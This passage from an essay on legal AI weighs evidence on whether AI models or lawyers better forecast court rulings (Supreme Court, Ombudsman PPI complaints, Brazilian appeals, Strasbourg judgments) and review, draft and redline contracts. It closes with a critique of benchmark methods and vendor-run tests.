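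Stillwell and Harrington report that the models systematically forecast too many ideologically divided rulings, particularly in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, often technical grounds. Scoring only the outcome hides this error. If a model forecasts a 6–3 conservative win and the Court rules the same way 9–0, the model has named the right winner and got six of the nine votes right. A lawyer who saw that the case depended on a narrow point of procedure, on which all nine justices would agree, would have understood it much better but would get the same credit for the outcome. The error is the best evidence in the recent forecasting studies that the models' forecasts lacked something lawyers would call judgment. But the study did not have lawyers forecast the same cases, so it cannot show that they would have avoided the error.

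*The Economist* built SCOTUSbot, a tool that simulates each justice from their votes, speeches and writings. According to the magazine's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026), SCOTUSbot forecast in May 2026 that President Trump would lose *Trump v. Barbara*, on birthright citizenship, by 8–1, and that the Court would side with him in *Trump v. Slaughter*, on his dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

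Both forecasts picked the right winner. The administration lost *Barbara* (Feldman, 2026, *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*), and the Court upheld the dismissal in *Slaughter* (George Washington Law Review, 2026, *Previews for the 2026 October Term of the Supreme Court*). The margin in *Barbara* seems to have been narrower than 8–1, judging by a podcast title that described the Court as having "Just Barely" preserved birthright citizenship (Bashman, 2026, *It's the End of the Term*). Neither success is strong evidence. Before the argument in *Barbara*, a *Washington Post* analysis had already called the administration's chances extremely low.

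*Chatrie v. United States* was harder to predict. Police had used a warrant to get Google's records of phones near a bank robbery, and after the argument the Associated Press reported that the justices seemed inclined to allow such warrants. In National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026), lawyers gave three commercial products, CoCounsel, Harvey and Lexis's Protégé, the same briefs and transcript and published the results before the ruling. All three forecast that Chatrie would win, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. The Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining his location records was a search, which was his main argument. The products did better than the reporters here, but the always-reverse rule also predicts reversal, and the testers say that one case proves nothing about reliability.

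### Hard to decide, easy to forecast

Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 90% of the Supreme Court's June rulings, against 67% of those from March, April and May. The Court tends to release its most controversial rulings in June, at the end of its term, and many observers consider these its most difficult. This suggests that cases that are hard for the judges are not necessarily harder to forecast. Some of the gap may come from the mix of reversals and affirmances in each month, since the model did poorly on affirmances, and the monthly groups are small. But the model and the crowd also did better on 6–3 rulings, where each got eight of nine right, than on the less divided 7–2 rulings, where the model got six of ten and the crowd five.

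*Mahmoud v. Taylor*, a 6–3 ruling from that term on whether parents could withdraw their children from public school lessons that used storybooks with LGBT themes, shows why. Deciding the case means weighing religious freedom against the authority of schools, which thoughtful people do differently, but forecasting it mostly requires knowing how the nine justices have weighed such things before. Muzyka attended the argument and came away believing that the justices had already made up their minds. He finds technical disputes about statutes harder to forecast because the justices often arrive without firm views.

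*Thompson v. United States* was such a dispute. The Court had to decide whether a federal criminal law against certain false statements to a bank regulator covers a statement that is misleading but literally true. The model forecast that Alito and Thomas, who seldom side with criminal defendants, would vote to uphold the conviction, but both voted to reverse. Stiglitz suspects that their commitment to the exact words of a statute outweighed their usual leaning, and that the model relied too heavily on that leaning.

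So a case that calls for a great deal of judgment need not be hard to forecast. A ruling is predictable when the judges who make it vote in regular patterns, and their votes can be most regular on the questions where their values are most engaged. Good forecasts of June rulings therefore count against the idea that judgment makes law unpredictable, but they do not show that a machine could make those rulings well. Other researchers have directly tested whether models can decide cases as judges do.

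Technical areas of law aren't always harder to forecast. The experts beat the statistical model on judicial power cases in 2002, but in October Term 2024 the Experience Model got 11 of 12 such cases right, two more than the always-reverse rule would have. It did worst in criminal procedure, where it got six of ten right, the same as the rule would have. It forecast reversal in all 16 cases on economic activity and was right in 12.

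Stiglitz offers several explanations for the low score in criminal procedure. The justices may use more discretion there, so the law itself determines less of the outcome. The model may have learned that field badly. Or criminal defendants, who face prison, may appeal on weak arguments that a company would have abandoned, so that the cases reaching the Court are unusually uncertain. The low score could also be due to chance. If every case in the term had been equally hard, there would have been about a 7% chance that four or more of the model's ten misses fell among the ten criminal cases, and nobody had chosen criminal procedure in advance as the field to test.

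Some of the rise in scores may also come from changes in the Court. Blackman thinks recent appointments have left fewer votes in doubt. Justice Sotomayor has taken the forecasts as a criticism of the justices (*Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’*, Washington Examiner, 2026). She worried that if a machine can foresee the rulings so well, the justices may not be open enough to new ideas.

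A worry like hers applies to litigants too, because all these models learn from past votes. Before *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case that ended legal segregation in American public schools, the Court had repeatedly declined to reconsider the doctrine of "separate but equal". Thurgood Marshall, who led the challenge, doubted that he had the votes to overturn it, but he and his colleagues brought the case anyway. Stiglitz thinks a predictive model would probably have forecast defeat.

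## Forecasting ordinary disputes

The US Supreme Court decides only a few dozen cases a year, so forecasters have little data to learn from. Most disputes go to much busier bodies. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2017), which settles complaints against British financial firms, reported in October that it was receiving about 4,000 complaints a week about payment protection insurance (PPI) and had about 200,000 waiting for an answer. PPI covers loan repayments if the borrower falls ill or loses a job, and banks had sold it to many people who did not need it.

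In the same month, CaseCrunch, a start-up run by four Cambridge law students, used these complaints in a public contest between its prediction program and London's commercial lawyers. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Beats Human Lawyers in CaseCrunch Prediction Showdown + DATA UPDATES* (2017) reports that over one week, 112 lawyers signed up to read the facts of real complaints, without names or dates, and say whether the Ombudsman had upheld each one. They worked unsupervised, could look up anything, and had links to the regulator's rules. A Cambridge law lecturer and an executive from a litigation-data company were the independent judges.

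The lawyers got 483 of 775 forecasts right (62.3%) and the program got 20,174 of 23,291 right (86.6%), according to Legal IT Insider's *‘Machine beats man’ in CaseCrunch lawyer challenge*. The BBC's *The robot lawyers are here* gives the lawyers' accuracy as 66.3%, but the raw counts support 62.3%.

CaseCrunch did not report what share of the contest's complaints had succeeded, so the exact score of a constant guess is unknown. *Slow-down in PPI decisions due to Plevin* (French, 2017) reported that the Ombudsman upheld 40% of PPI complaints in the second quarter of 2017, down from 57% a year earlier. Always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time in the later period, and always answering "yes" would have been right 57% of the time in the earlier one. With 775 forecasts, the lawyers' true accuracy could plausibly be from 59% to 66%, so they may have done no better than someone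 who gave the same answer every time.

The program's score has a different problem. It covers all 23,291 complaints that the Ombudsman had released to CaseCrunch, so the program apparently learned from the same collection that supplied its test. That is legitimate if the developers hid each complaint from the version of the program that forecast it, but the published accounts don't specify whether they did. They describe the 86.6% as a "validation accuracy", which usually means a score on cases the developers held back while building a program. Developers often adjust a program until that score looks good, so careful researchers keep a further set of cases for a single final test.

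### What the lawyers lacked

Ralph Cox, a patent litigator who came to hear the results, thought the contest was unfair. He said the program had the entire database while the lawyers had no real experience of PPI, although the organisers had said the subject matched most participants' background. Nadia Abdul, one of the founders, conceded that the unfairness had worried the team. Her colleague Ludwig Bull replied that a machine will always have these advantages.

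The rules that the lawyers could read list the facts that ought to count in a PPI complaint, but not how much each one weighs in practice, such as whether a saleswoman's silence about an exclusion usually decides the case against the bank or only sometimes does. A program can learn this by comparing facts with results in thousands of decided complaints. The lawyers in this contest couldn't do the same, because they read about seven complaints each on average and never saw the results. Felix Steffek, the contest's legal judge, told the BBC that specialists in PPI claims might have done better.

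De Menezes-Neto and Clementino (2022) ran a better test, with specialists, in *Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals*. They studied appeals from the federal small claims courts of north-eastern Brazil, where about two-thirds of cases concern social security or welfare benefits. They trained three language-processing programs on 612,961 appeals decided by March 2018 and tested them on later ones. Each program read only the trial judge's ruling, which was written before the appeal was decided. The human forecasters were 5 federal judges and 17 judicial clerks, who had spent an average of 8 years working only on small claims. They forecast the outcomes of 690 of the later appeals.

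Because appeal panels leave 79% of rulings unchanged, a forecaster who always predicted no change would be right 79% of the time. The researchers therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient instead of relying on accuracy. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect forecasts. The best program scored 0.37 and the experts 0.13. Suppose that 21 of 100 appeals succeed and a forecaster picks 21 as likely winners. About 4 of those picks would be right by chance. A score of 0.13 corresponds to 6 or 7 correct picks, and 0.37 to 10 or 11.

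So the program clearly did better than people who work on such cases every day, but it was not very good. In the example, a forecaster with the program's score gets 79 of the 100 appeals right, as many as someone who predicts that every appeal will fail. The experts were volunteers, and only one of them looked at each appeal, so a panel might have done somewhat better. Still, the Brazilian experts lost to the program without having the excuse that the lawyers in London had.

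### Lawyers forecasting their own cases

Lawyers might reasonably object that in their work they forecast cases they have prepared themselves, where they can question the client and assess the opponent, rather than strangers' complaints. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, tested that skill on 481 American litigators in 44 states. Each lawyer picked a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months, named the minimum result that would count as a win, and estimated the probability of doing at least that well. The researchers telephoned after the case ended and compared the result with the goal.

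On average the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance, and 57% of them succeeded. Those who acted for civil plaintiffs were the furthest out.

| Lawyer acting for | Stated chance of meeting the goal | Met or beat the goal | Said afterwards that they had met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 65% | 52% | 60% |
| Civil defendant | 65% | 63% | 70% |
| Prosecution | 73% | 67% | 77% |
| Criminal defendant | 50% | 44% | 60% |
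| All | 64% | 57% | 66% |

The average gap of seven points hides how poor a guide the lawyers' confidence was for clients. Lawyers who put their chances at 45% or lower (27% on average) met their goals nearly 48% of the time, while those who were 86% to 100% sure met them only 70% of the time, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Stated confidence was about 60 points higher in the second group, but the success rate was only 22 points higher.

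Experience made no difference to overconfidence. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice estimated a 63% chance of success on average and succeeded 55% of the time, while less experienced lawyers estimated 65% and succeeded 57% of the time. The researchers asked some lawyers to list reasons they might fail before giving a probability, but their average confidence was the same as everyone else's.

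The last column of the table may explain why practice doesn't help. When the researchers asked lawyers how the case had gone, without reminding them of the goal they had set, more reported success than had achieved it. Two-thirds of those who had missed their goal were pleased with the result. Lawyers who remember a missed goal as a success don't see an error to correct. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also point to lawyers' duty to argue for their clients and their need to look confident to win clients.

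The analysis left out 378 of the 859 lawyers who gave a forecast, mostly because their trials had been postponed, and delayed cases may differ from the rest. The lawyers also chose their own targets and could work harder or settle to reach them, so this was a looser kind of forecast than naming the winner of an appeal. No program forecast the same cases, so the study doesn't show whether one would have done better. It does weaken the idea that closeness to a case gives lawyers an advantage in predicting its outcome.

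### How a finished judgment leaks its result

Much of the research on predicting judgments includes no human forecasters, and many of its high scores come from leakage. Studies of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg show how leakage happens. The court decides whether a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights and publishes its judgments online in a standard format.

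Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, took 584 of the court's judgments on torture and degrading treatment, fair trial, and private and family life. Half had found a violation and half had not, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers removed the part that announces the result, counted the words and short phrases in what remained, and trained a program to predict violations from them. Its average accuracy was 79%. The most useful part of the text was the court's account of the circumstances of the case, which gave 76% by itself.

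But the court wrote that account knowing how it had ruled, so the details it included, such as the letters that the baker's landlord ignored, could reveal the result.

Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the court's wording "may be tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome", and said they used judgments because they could not get the applications and briefs. They also noted that the Strasbourg court mostly takes the facts from national courts and that the parties seldom dispute them. This reduces the leakage of the outcome into the text but doesn't eliminate it, because the court still chooses which of the agreed facts to include.

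Time is another source of leakage. Aletras and colleagues split their cases into training and test sets at random, so the program could learn from a 2012 judgment and then "predict" one from 2008. De Menezes-Neto and Clementino explain that this inflates scores because courts change over the years, and similar cases are more likely to end the same way if they are close together in date. They therefore tested their own programs only on later appeals than those used for training.

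Masha Medvedeva and two colleagues measured the effect of time on Strasbourg cases in 2020. Their program averaged 75% accuracy across nine articles of the Convention when they ignored dates, but only 58% to 68% when it had to learn from earlier cases and predict later ones. Even the lower scores came from text that the court had written, so forecasting from the application would probably be harder still. Medvedeva and Pauline McBride later surveyed more than 150 studies of "judgment prediction" and found that only about 7% of them predicted court decisions. Most of the rest classified existing judgments, and a 79% score on that task is little evidence of whether a program could replace a lawyer's forecast.

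### GPT-5.4 on free speech

Older programs gave a result without reasons. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the facts of recent Strasbourg cases on freedom of expression and asked it to forecast the ruling and write the legal assessment. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced. They collected 30 cases and scored 22 of them.

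The court decides such cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with expression, whether a law allowed the interference, whether the aim was legitimate, and whether the measure was necessary in a democratic society. The last step, which weighs the harm to the speaker against the state's reasons, needs the most judgment. In one version of the test, the model received only brief instructions. In another, it received an expert's description of the four steps. In a third, it received the court's own guide and had to work out the steps itself.

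The model forecast 82% of the rulings correctly with brief instructions and 77% with either kind of help. The court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so always answering "violation" would have matched these results to within one case.

The model's reasoning looked better than its forecasts. Three senior law students compared each of its assessments with the court's and gave average marks between 3.95 and 4.45 out of 5 for thoroughness. Nearly every assessment included all four steps, even when nobody had told the model what they were. Yet the marks barely correlated with whether the forecast was right (0.08). Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of legal reasoning. They may be correct, but each version of the test had only four or five wrong forecasts, and a moderate correlation could easily go undetected with so few errors.

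Raina and colleagues also examined one case closely. *Tergek v Türkiye* concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The court accepted that bulky loose papers can hide messages and that prison staff can't reasonably check every page, so it found the restriction proportionate. The model's assessments missed this point and scored 2 out of 5 for the final step. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of tacit knowledge, in this case of what it takes to run a prison. The model also went wrong on whether a law allowed the restriction, but that error is more understandable, because the parties agreed that one did and the researchers had not given the model the parties' arguments.

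Leakage may have helped the model throughout. It read the court's own version of the facts, and the researchers gave it the list of precedents the court had cited. About half of the cases also came out before the model's training data ended. Even so, it forecast poorly, doing no better than a constant answer. But no lawyers attempted the same 22 cases, and given how the Brazilian experts and the London lawyers performed, they might not have beaten the constant answer either.

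### Many cases or little judgment

Programs may have won the London and Brazilian contests because small, repetitive disputes need little judgment, or because there were so many past cases to learn from. Neither contest can separate these explanations, because PPI complaints are numerous and alike, and so are benefit appeals.

French custody disputes come closer to separating them, because they are numerous and give judges wide discretion. The Civil Code lists what a judge may consider in deciding where a child will live, but does not rank these factors or presume in favour of either parent. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) used 18,937 custody rulings by French appeal courts. He trained some programs each on one judge's past rulings, and another on rulings by many judges. He scored them by F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The best single-judge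 programs scored 92.85 and the general one 82.63, although the general one had 20 to 100 times as many rulings to learn from.

If that holds up, French family judges use their discretion about as predictably as the Supreme Court's justices vote in contested cases. A few hundred decisions by the judge in question were also more useful for forecasting than thousands by other judges. Both conclusions should be discounted somewhat. Zambrano used language models to extract the facts from finished rulings, so the scores include some of the leakage found in the Strasbourg studies, and the highest scores come from the best of many programs, each built for one judge. He also did not have lawyers forecast the same cases, and a family lawyer who has appeared before one judge for twenty years may know that judge's habits quite well.

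No study has yet compared lawyers and programs on disputes that need different amounts of judgment but have equally many precedents. On present evidence, a program's lead in forecasting seems to depend more on how many similar past cases there are than on how little judgment those cases required. Lawyers therefore have the best chance of an advantage in unusual disputes, such as a new statute's first test in court or a contract that nobody has litigated before, though they also have the least experience with such disputes.

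## Reviewing and drafting contracts

Most contracts never come before a court, so researchers who test contract review have no ruling to score answers against. They usually ask lawyers to write an answer key, so the results depend on who those lawyers were and how much they agreed.

Suppose a supermarket chain is considering selling the baker's bread and asks to see her recipes. It sends her a confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which each side promises to keep the other's secrets. One clause requires a party that leaks a secret to notify the other "promptly".

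Her lawyer first has to find that clause. *CUAD* (2021), a collection of 510 contracts with 13,101 labelled clauses, calls this the lowest level of contract review. He then compares the clause with what his client wants. Companies that sign many such agreements keep a playbook, which according to *PolicyGuard* (2026) records their preferred positions, acceptable fallback wording and known problem clauses. If the baker's standard is immediate written notice, the clause fails on both counts, because "promptly" is looser than "immediately" and a phone call would satisfy it.

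It is harder to judge whether that matters. Nobody can make a recipe secret again once it gets out, and a phone call is difficult to prove later. But the chain has other bakers to choose from, and she may have a worse problem elsewhere in the draft, such as a clause that lets the chain sell similar bread. A lawyer who objects to everything could lose her the deal. If he does object, he marks his proposed changes on the draft, which is called redlining. He could add the words "in writing" and leave the rest alone, or replace the whole clause with his own.

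Finding and comparing contract terms is mostly routine, although a vague standard such as "reasonable notice" requires some judgment. Deciding whether a difference matters always requires judgment. Drafting new wording requires judgment when the lawyer can choose what to propose, but hardly any when both sides have already settled the terms. The best-known tests of contract review don't go beyond comparison.

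### LawGeex against 20 lawyers

In February 2018 LawGeex, an Israeli company that sold contract-review software, published the results of a contest between its program and 20 experienced US-trained lawyers. Each lawyer had up to four hours to look for 30 preset issues in five confidentiality agreements. The agreements were real ones from companies including Enron and Cargill, according to *AI Proves to Be the Best Legal Mind for Contract Reviews* (Feldman, 2018), and LawGeex had trained the program on thousands of others.

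LawGeex's program reviewed NDAs with 94% accuracy, compared with an average of 85% for the lawyers. It took 26 seconds, while the lawyers took 92 minutes on average. Their times ranged from 51 to 156 minutes, according to Artificial Lawyer's *LawGeex Hits 94% Accuracy in NDA Review vs 85% for Human Lawyers* (2018).

LawGeex's "accuracy" is an F-score, the measure that Zambrano used on French custody rulings. If an agreement contains 12 issues and a lawyer flags ten, of which eight are real, she has found 67% of the issues and 80% of her flags are correct. Her F-score, which combines the two percentages, is 73%.

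Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* reported that one of the 20 lawyers found only 55% of the issues in one agreement, while the best two averaged 95% across all five, one point above the program. The program still beat the average experienced lawyer, and a company with many routine agreements to review would probably not have lawyers as good as the best two.

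Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised on the test, thought it understated the gain from AI, because the lawyers gave the work their full attention and in ordinary practice they would be tired or rushed. That is a fair point about finding clauses, but the test left out the harder part of the job. Academic lawyers had chosen the issues and written the model answers, so neither the lawyers nor the program had to decide what to look for, whether an issue was worth raising, or what to propose. The test covered finding and comparing on one short, highly standard type of contract, and the company selling the program ran it and announced the result. The result is also dated, because the program was a specialised tool that predates the current language models.

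### Noticing an issue and locating it

Six years later, Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues at Onit, which sells software to legal departments, ran a similar contest with general-purpose language models (*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, 2024). They used ten real procurement contracts (agreements to buy goods or services) from the United States and New Zealand. They excluded confidentiality agreements, which they considered too short to be a serious test.

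The human reviewers were junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers from firms that handle legal work in bulk at low rates. Everyone received a description of the parties and a playbook checklist. For each item, a reviewer had to say whether the contract met the standard and identify the passage that determined the answer. The answer key was the majority view of a group of senior lawyers.

| Reviewer | Noticing issues (F-score) | Locating them (F-score) | Minutes per contract | Cost per contract |
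|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced reviewers | 0.87 | 0.77 | 201 | $36.85 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 4.7 | $0.25 |
| Junior lawyers | 0.86 | 0.67 | 56 | $74.26 |
| GPT-4 (32k version) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 2.1 | $1.24 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 2.1 | $0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.4 | $0.05 |

The best model tied with the human reviewers at noticing issues. The outsourced reviewers were best at locating them, and three of the models beat the junior lawyers. With only ten contracts, gaps of one or two hundredths mean very little. The cost figures exclude the time a lawyer would need to check a model's work and about 16 hours spent setting up and testing the instructions, though the researchers say briefing the human reviewers took about as long.

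Many of the models' mistakes came from comparing contracts carelessly with the required standards. One standard called for immediate written notice of a leak, but the contract only required notifying the other side "promptly". GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 both reported that the contract met the standard. Claude 2.1 approved a publicity clause that seemed to require written consent, but missed an exception that let the other party put the client's name on its customer lists. All these models are long out of date.

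The finding about the senior lawyers has held up better. Martin and colleagues measured how consistently each group answered using Cronbach's alpha, which equals 1 when everybody gives the same pattern of answers. The outsourced reviewers scored 1, the junior lawyers 0.77 and the senior lawyers 0.72. The senior lawyers, whose votes set the answer key, were therefore the least consistent group, and a junior lawyer who agreed with an outvoted senior was marked wrong.

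Alpha doesn't show how often the senior lawyers disagreed, so it is hard to tell how many of the key's answers were close calls. The study also gives no score for one senior lawyer measured against the others. Without that score, 0.87 could be well below what a senior lawyer would get or about as high as anyone could score. The outsourced reviewers agreed completely with one another but still differed from the key fairly often, so consistency doesn't prove that a reviewer is right.

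### Drafting

LegalBenchmarks.ai, a project led by Anna Guo, compared 13 AI tools with in-house commercial lawyers on 30 real drafting tasks in September 2025. The lawyers averaged ten years' experience. The researchers counted a draft as reliable if it was factually accurate and legally adequate, which they judged by automated scoring against set criteria and by expert review.

The lawyers produced reliable first drafts 56.7% of the time, according to LawNext, a legal technology news site. The AI tools averaged 57% and ranged from 44% to 73.3%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. The best lawyer reached 70%, which is one fewer reliable draft than Gemini over the 30 tasks. Newer models have since replaced both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

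The errors partly fit the claim that expert judgment resists automation better than simpler tasks. One task called for a 10% penalty, which every tool copied correctly and one lawyer wrote as 9%. The lawyers were better at working out what a client wanted and at avoiding needless concessions to the other side. But their clearest win, on a task with several source documents, came from reading a company's details off a screenshot, which is a simple lookup task. When a draft carried a serious legal risk, the specialised legal tools included a warning in 83% of their outputs and the general tools in 55%, while the lawyers never included one. One such risk was a penalty clause that a New York court might refuse to enforce.

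The researchers took the warnings as evidence that AI can exercise legal judgment, and spotting an unenforceable clause is certainly part of a lawyer's expertise. But the lawyers may have noticed some of the risks and handed over the draft they had been asked for, planning to raise the problem in conversation. The scores don't show whether a lawyer missed a risk or just didn't mention it.

*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a paper on a small language model for Japanese law, seems at first to support the claim more strongly. It uses two tests built from model contracts that the Japanese government publishes with official commentary. In the first, the language model wrote a whole contract from a list of agreed terms and scored 83%. In the second, it had to find the risks in a single clause, list points to negotiate and suggest new wording, and covered only 24% of the points in the commentary. Claude Opus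 5.5, a much stronger model from 2026, covered 48%.

The model did far better at carrying out decisions than at making them. But no lawyer took either test. The points come from a committee that had thought about each clause at length, and a good lawyer working alone might also think of only half of them. Opus 5.5 graded the answers, including its own.

### Two companies test their own products

LegalOn and Ivo, which both sell contract-review software, published comparisons in 2026. Each company ranked its own product above the general-purpose models.

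LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) reports 3,282 comparisons on 21 standards that a contract had to meet. In each comparison, a language model read two reviews without knowing which system had produced them and chose the better one. LegalOn's product came first on all 21 standards, but it checked each standard separately, while its rivals had to check a contract against all of them in one pass. LegalOn builds on the same kind of general models, so much of its lead could come from splitting up the work, which a lawyer using a general model can also do. The published figures are preferences, so they don't measure how often either review was correct. Lawyers checked a sample of the verdicts but did no reviews of their own.

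The types of error LegalOn describes are more useful than its ranking. It found that general models miss numerical limits, accept a clause that meets only one of two conditions, and overlook the absence of a required statement. One standard required a confidentiality agreement to define the purpose of sharing information, but general models tended to treat the agreement's existence as proof of a purpose. If LegalOn is right, they were failing at routine comparison, the part of the job that should be easiest to automate.

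One of LegalOn's examples contradicts itself. Its standard is that a lease must let the tenant transfer the premises without consent, but LegalOn then warns that a bad review could leave "your tenant" with that same right. The standard would suit a tenant, while the warning would suit a landlord. Whether a clause is a risk depends on which side the client is on, so a reviewer who has lost track of the client can't tell whether a difference from the standard matters.

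In April 2026, Ivo compared two AI products with a special counsel, a senior lawyer below partner, at one of the 25 highest-earning American law firms. The lawyer and both products redlined the same 19 contracts using playbooks. Three other lawyers scored the results blind on issue spotting, precision of edits, formatting, comments and judgment. Out of 10, the special counsel averaged 4.56, Ivo's product 4.52, and Claude for Word, Anthropic's add-in running Opus 4.6, 3.50. The special counsel took about 10 hours to redline all 19 contracts. Ivo says its product averaged 2 minutes 45 seconds per contract, or under an hour in total.

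Ivo calls the study independent, but Leong's post on the company's blog, *Independent benchmark study*, says that Ivo conducted it and asked the three judges to take part. A single lawyer is also a weak baseline, since the 20 lawyers in the LawGeex contest varied widely. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Word Is Weak, Suggests Ivo* (2026) remarked that none of the scores looked amazing. The experienced lawyers who gave a senior colleague less than five out of ten may be strict markers, or they may have wanted different changes.

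Leong reports that Ivo's product outscored the lawyer on judgment, which the study defined as choosing the right outcome for the client. Since the lawyer came out slightly ahead overall, the lawyer must have led on at least one other criterion. This is the opposite of what we would expect if judgment resisted automation better than simpler tasks, although the evidence is one seller's account of one lawyer. In a later announcement, Ivo acknowledged that a static playbook is not enough because it ignores what the deal is worth, what the company has since conceded, and whether a clause applies.

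### Predicting a missing clause

In *Generative Gap Filling*, the law professors Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real signed contracts, hid a clause that the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to work out from the remaining text what it provided. They checked the answers against the clause itself, so no panel had to agree on the correct answer. This is a firmer test than graders' preferences, though AI does well on those too. In Salinas et al. (2026), law professors preferred AI answers on contract law about 75% of the time.

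In one contract, an agency had arranged a concert for a rapper. The researchers invented a dispute in which he fell, hurt himself and cancelled the show, and asked whether the agency still earned its commission. Readers chose among four answers. The hidden clause gave the agency its full commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. The other two disputes concerned a client who settled an injury claim without his lawyers' knowledge, and a tea company that forecast that it would need extra bottles and then refused to take them.

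Guessing would score 25%. The 465 members of the public averaged 55%, law students did slightly better, and 48 lawyers and judges, with a median of 18.5 years in practice, scored 59%. Six language models averaged 88%, ranging from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer versions have since replaced these models.

This matters for the claim about judgment because lawyers have long thought that a judge who supplies a missing term is making a decision rather than reading the contract. Arbel and Hoffman argue that the rest of the document contains much more evidence of the deal than scholars assumed. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. Models trained on enormous amounts of text would have an advantage in forming those general expectations.

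The models were nearly perfect on commercially normal terms but right about 60% of the time on unusual ones. A follow-up question in the bottle dispute was what price the manufacturer could charge. The hidden clause allowed a choice between the current market price and the cost of materials plus storage. None of the 84 model runs that had answered the first question correctly got this one right, and 81 chose the price listed in the contract. The human readers did much better.

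Three disputes are a small sample, and the researchers found the volunteer lawyers largely through alumni networks. Arbel and Hoffman also call one of the wrong answers in the bottle dispute sensible. The contracts came from court files, so they may have been in the models' training data. However, the researchers could not find two of them on the free public sites they checked, and the models did worst on the third, the bottle contract. The results also held up when the researchers tested the models on 119 other recent contracts.

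The researchers asked what two parties had agreed, but a lawyer reviewing a draft acts for one of them. Knowing that agencies usually keep their commission helps the rapper's lawyer recognise a standard clause, but it doesn't settle whether this rapper, who has a bad knee and a long tour ahead, should accept it.

### Proofreading and bargaining

Some routine contract work is still hard for language models. *ContractScrub*, a test published in 2026, covers the last check before signing, when a lawyer looks for misused defined terms, wrong cross-references and inconsistent wording. Experienced lawyers wrote the test contracts. Only one leading model found more than 60% of the errors, averaged across the types. In results from August, *Thomson* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 65.4 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 61.7. No lawyers took the test, and people also miss wrong cross-references.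 But the task requires patience and almost no judgment, so a model's difficulty with a task is a poor guide to how much judgment the task needs.

RedlineBench, which the law firm Crosby and the AI training-data company micro1 released in 2026, covers the client's aims and bargaining position, which most of the other tests leave out. Practising lawyers negotiated software contracts between a small start-up and much larger customers, with two turns for each side. At each turn they listed the points a good redline should cover. The start-up was the weaker party in every scenario, and in one it had to win the deal on almost any terms. Each model received its side's playbook and a description of the deal, then wrote a redline at every turn. A panel of three language models graded the redlines against the lawyers' points.

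Of the four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest at 50.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored lowest at 44.4%. All four did worst on the opening turn, when they had to decide what to object to in a clean contract. They scored between 17.9% and 30.3% on that turn, compared with 50% to 59% on later turns. Every model also scored lower when acting for the start-up, which had to protect its position without frightening off a bigger customer.

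The models also accepted too many of the other side's changes. They accepted 80% to 99% of the changes the lawyers thought should stand, but pushed back on only 6% to 50% of those the lawyers thought should not. The models' edits were longer too, averaging between 318 and 518 characters against 101 for the lawyers, who tended to change a few words and leave the rest of the paragraph alone.

This is the most direct evidence from contract work that models lag on judgment, but Crosby and micro1 have a commercial interest in finding shortcomings that better training could fix. The test also doesn't score a lawyer against other lawyers' points, which would settle the comparison. The Vals AI report, which includes redlining among its seven tasks, does score lawyers on the same work as the models. A lawyer would probably beat 30% on the opening turn, because the lawyers agreed most about what mattered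 there. They agreed less about which concessions to make in later turns, so a lawyer's score there would probably be harder to distinguish from a model's.

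## Lawyers and AI products on the same office tasks

Contract review is one part of an office lawyer's work. In February 2025 Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, published scores for lawyers and four AI products on seven kinds of task, from copying a clause out of an agreement to rewording one. Because it marked all seven in much the same way, its report comes close to testing whether legal judgment resists automation better than simpler tasks do.

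Eight American law firms, including Reed Smith and McDermott Will & Emery, supplied the questions and wrote a model answer for each, along with a rubric listing the points a good answer has to contain. Vals AI then asked Cognia Law, a company that supplies legal staff, to find average lawyers with the right skills. These lawyers took the questions for ordinary client work and didn't know anyone would compare them with software. They had two weeks, and some documents ran to 900 pages.

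The products were CoCounsel from Thomson Reuters, Vincent AI from vLex, Harvey Assistant from the start-up Harvey, and Oliver from Vecflow, a smaller start-up. All four ran on language models that newer ones have long since replaced.

A language model marked each answer pass or fail on one rubric point at a time, and for most tasks the score is the share of points passed. Vals AI reviewed the failing marks a second time, and estimated that marking everything by hand would have taken one person more than 400 hours. The method was the same for lawyers and AI products, and it has the usual limits of an answer key.

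### The lawyers' lead, task by task

The order of this table is a rough attempt to rank Vals AI's tasks by how much judgment they need, starting with the least. Vals AI did not rank them this way.

| Task | What the respondent has to decide | Lawyers | Best product | Lawyers' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting text from documents | Which passage the question means | 71.1% | 75.1% (Harvey) | −4.0 points |
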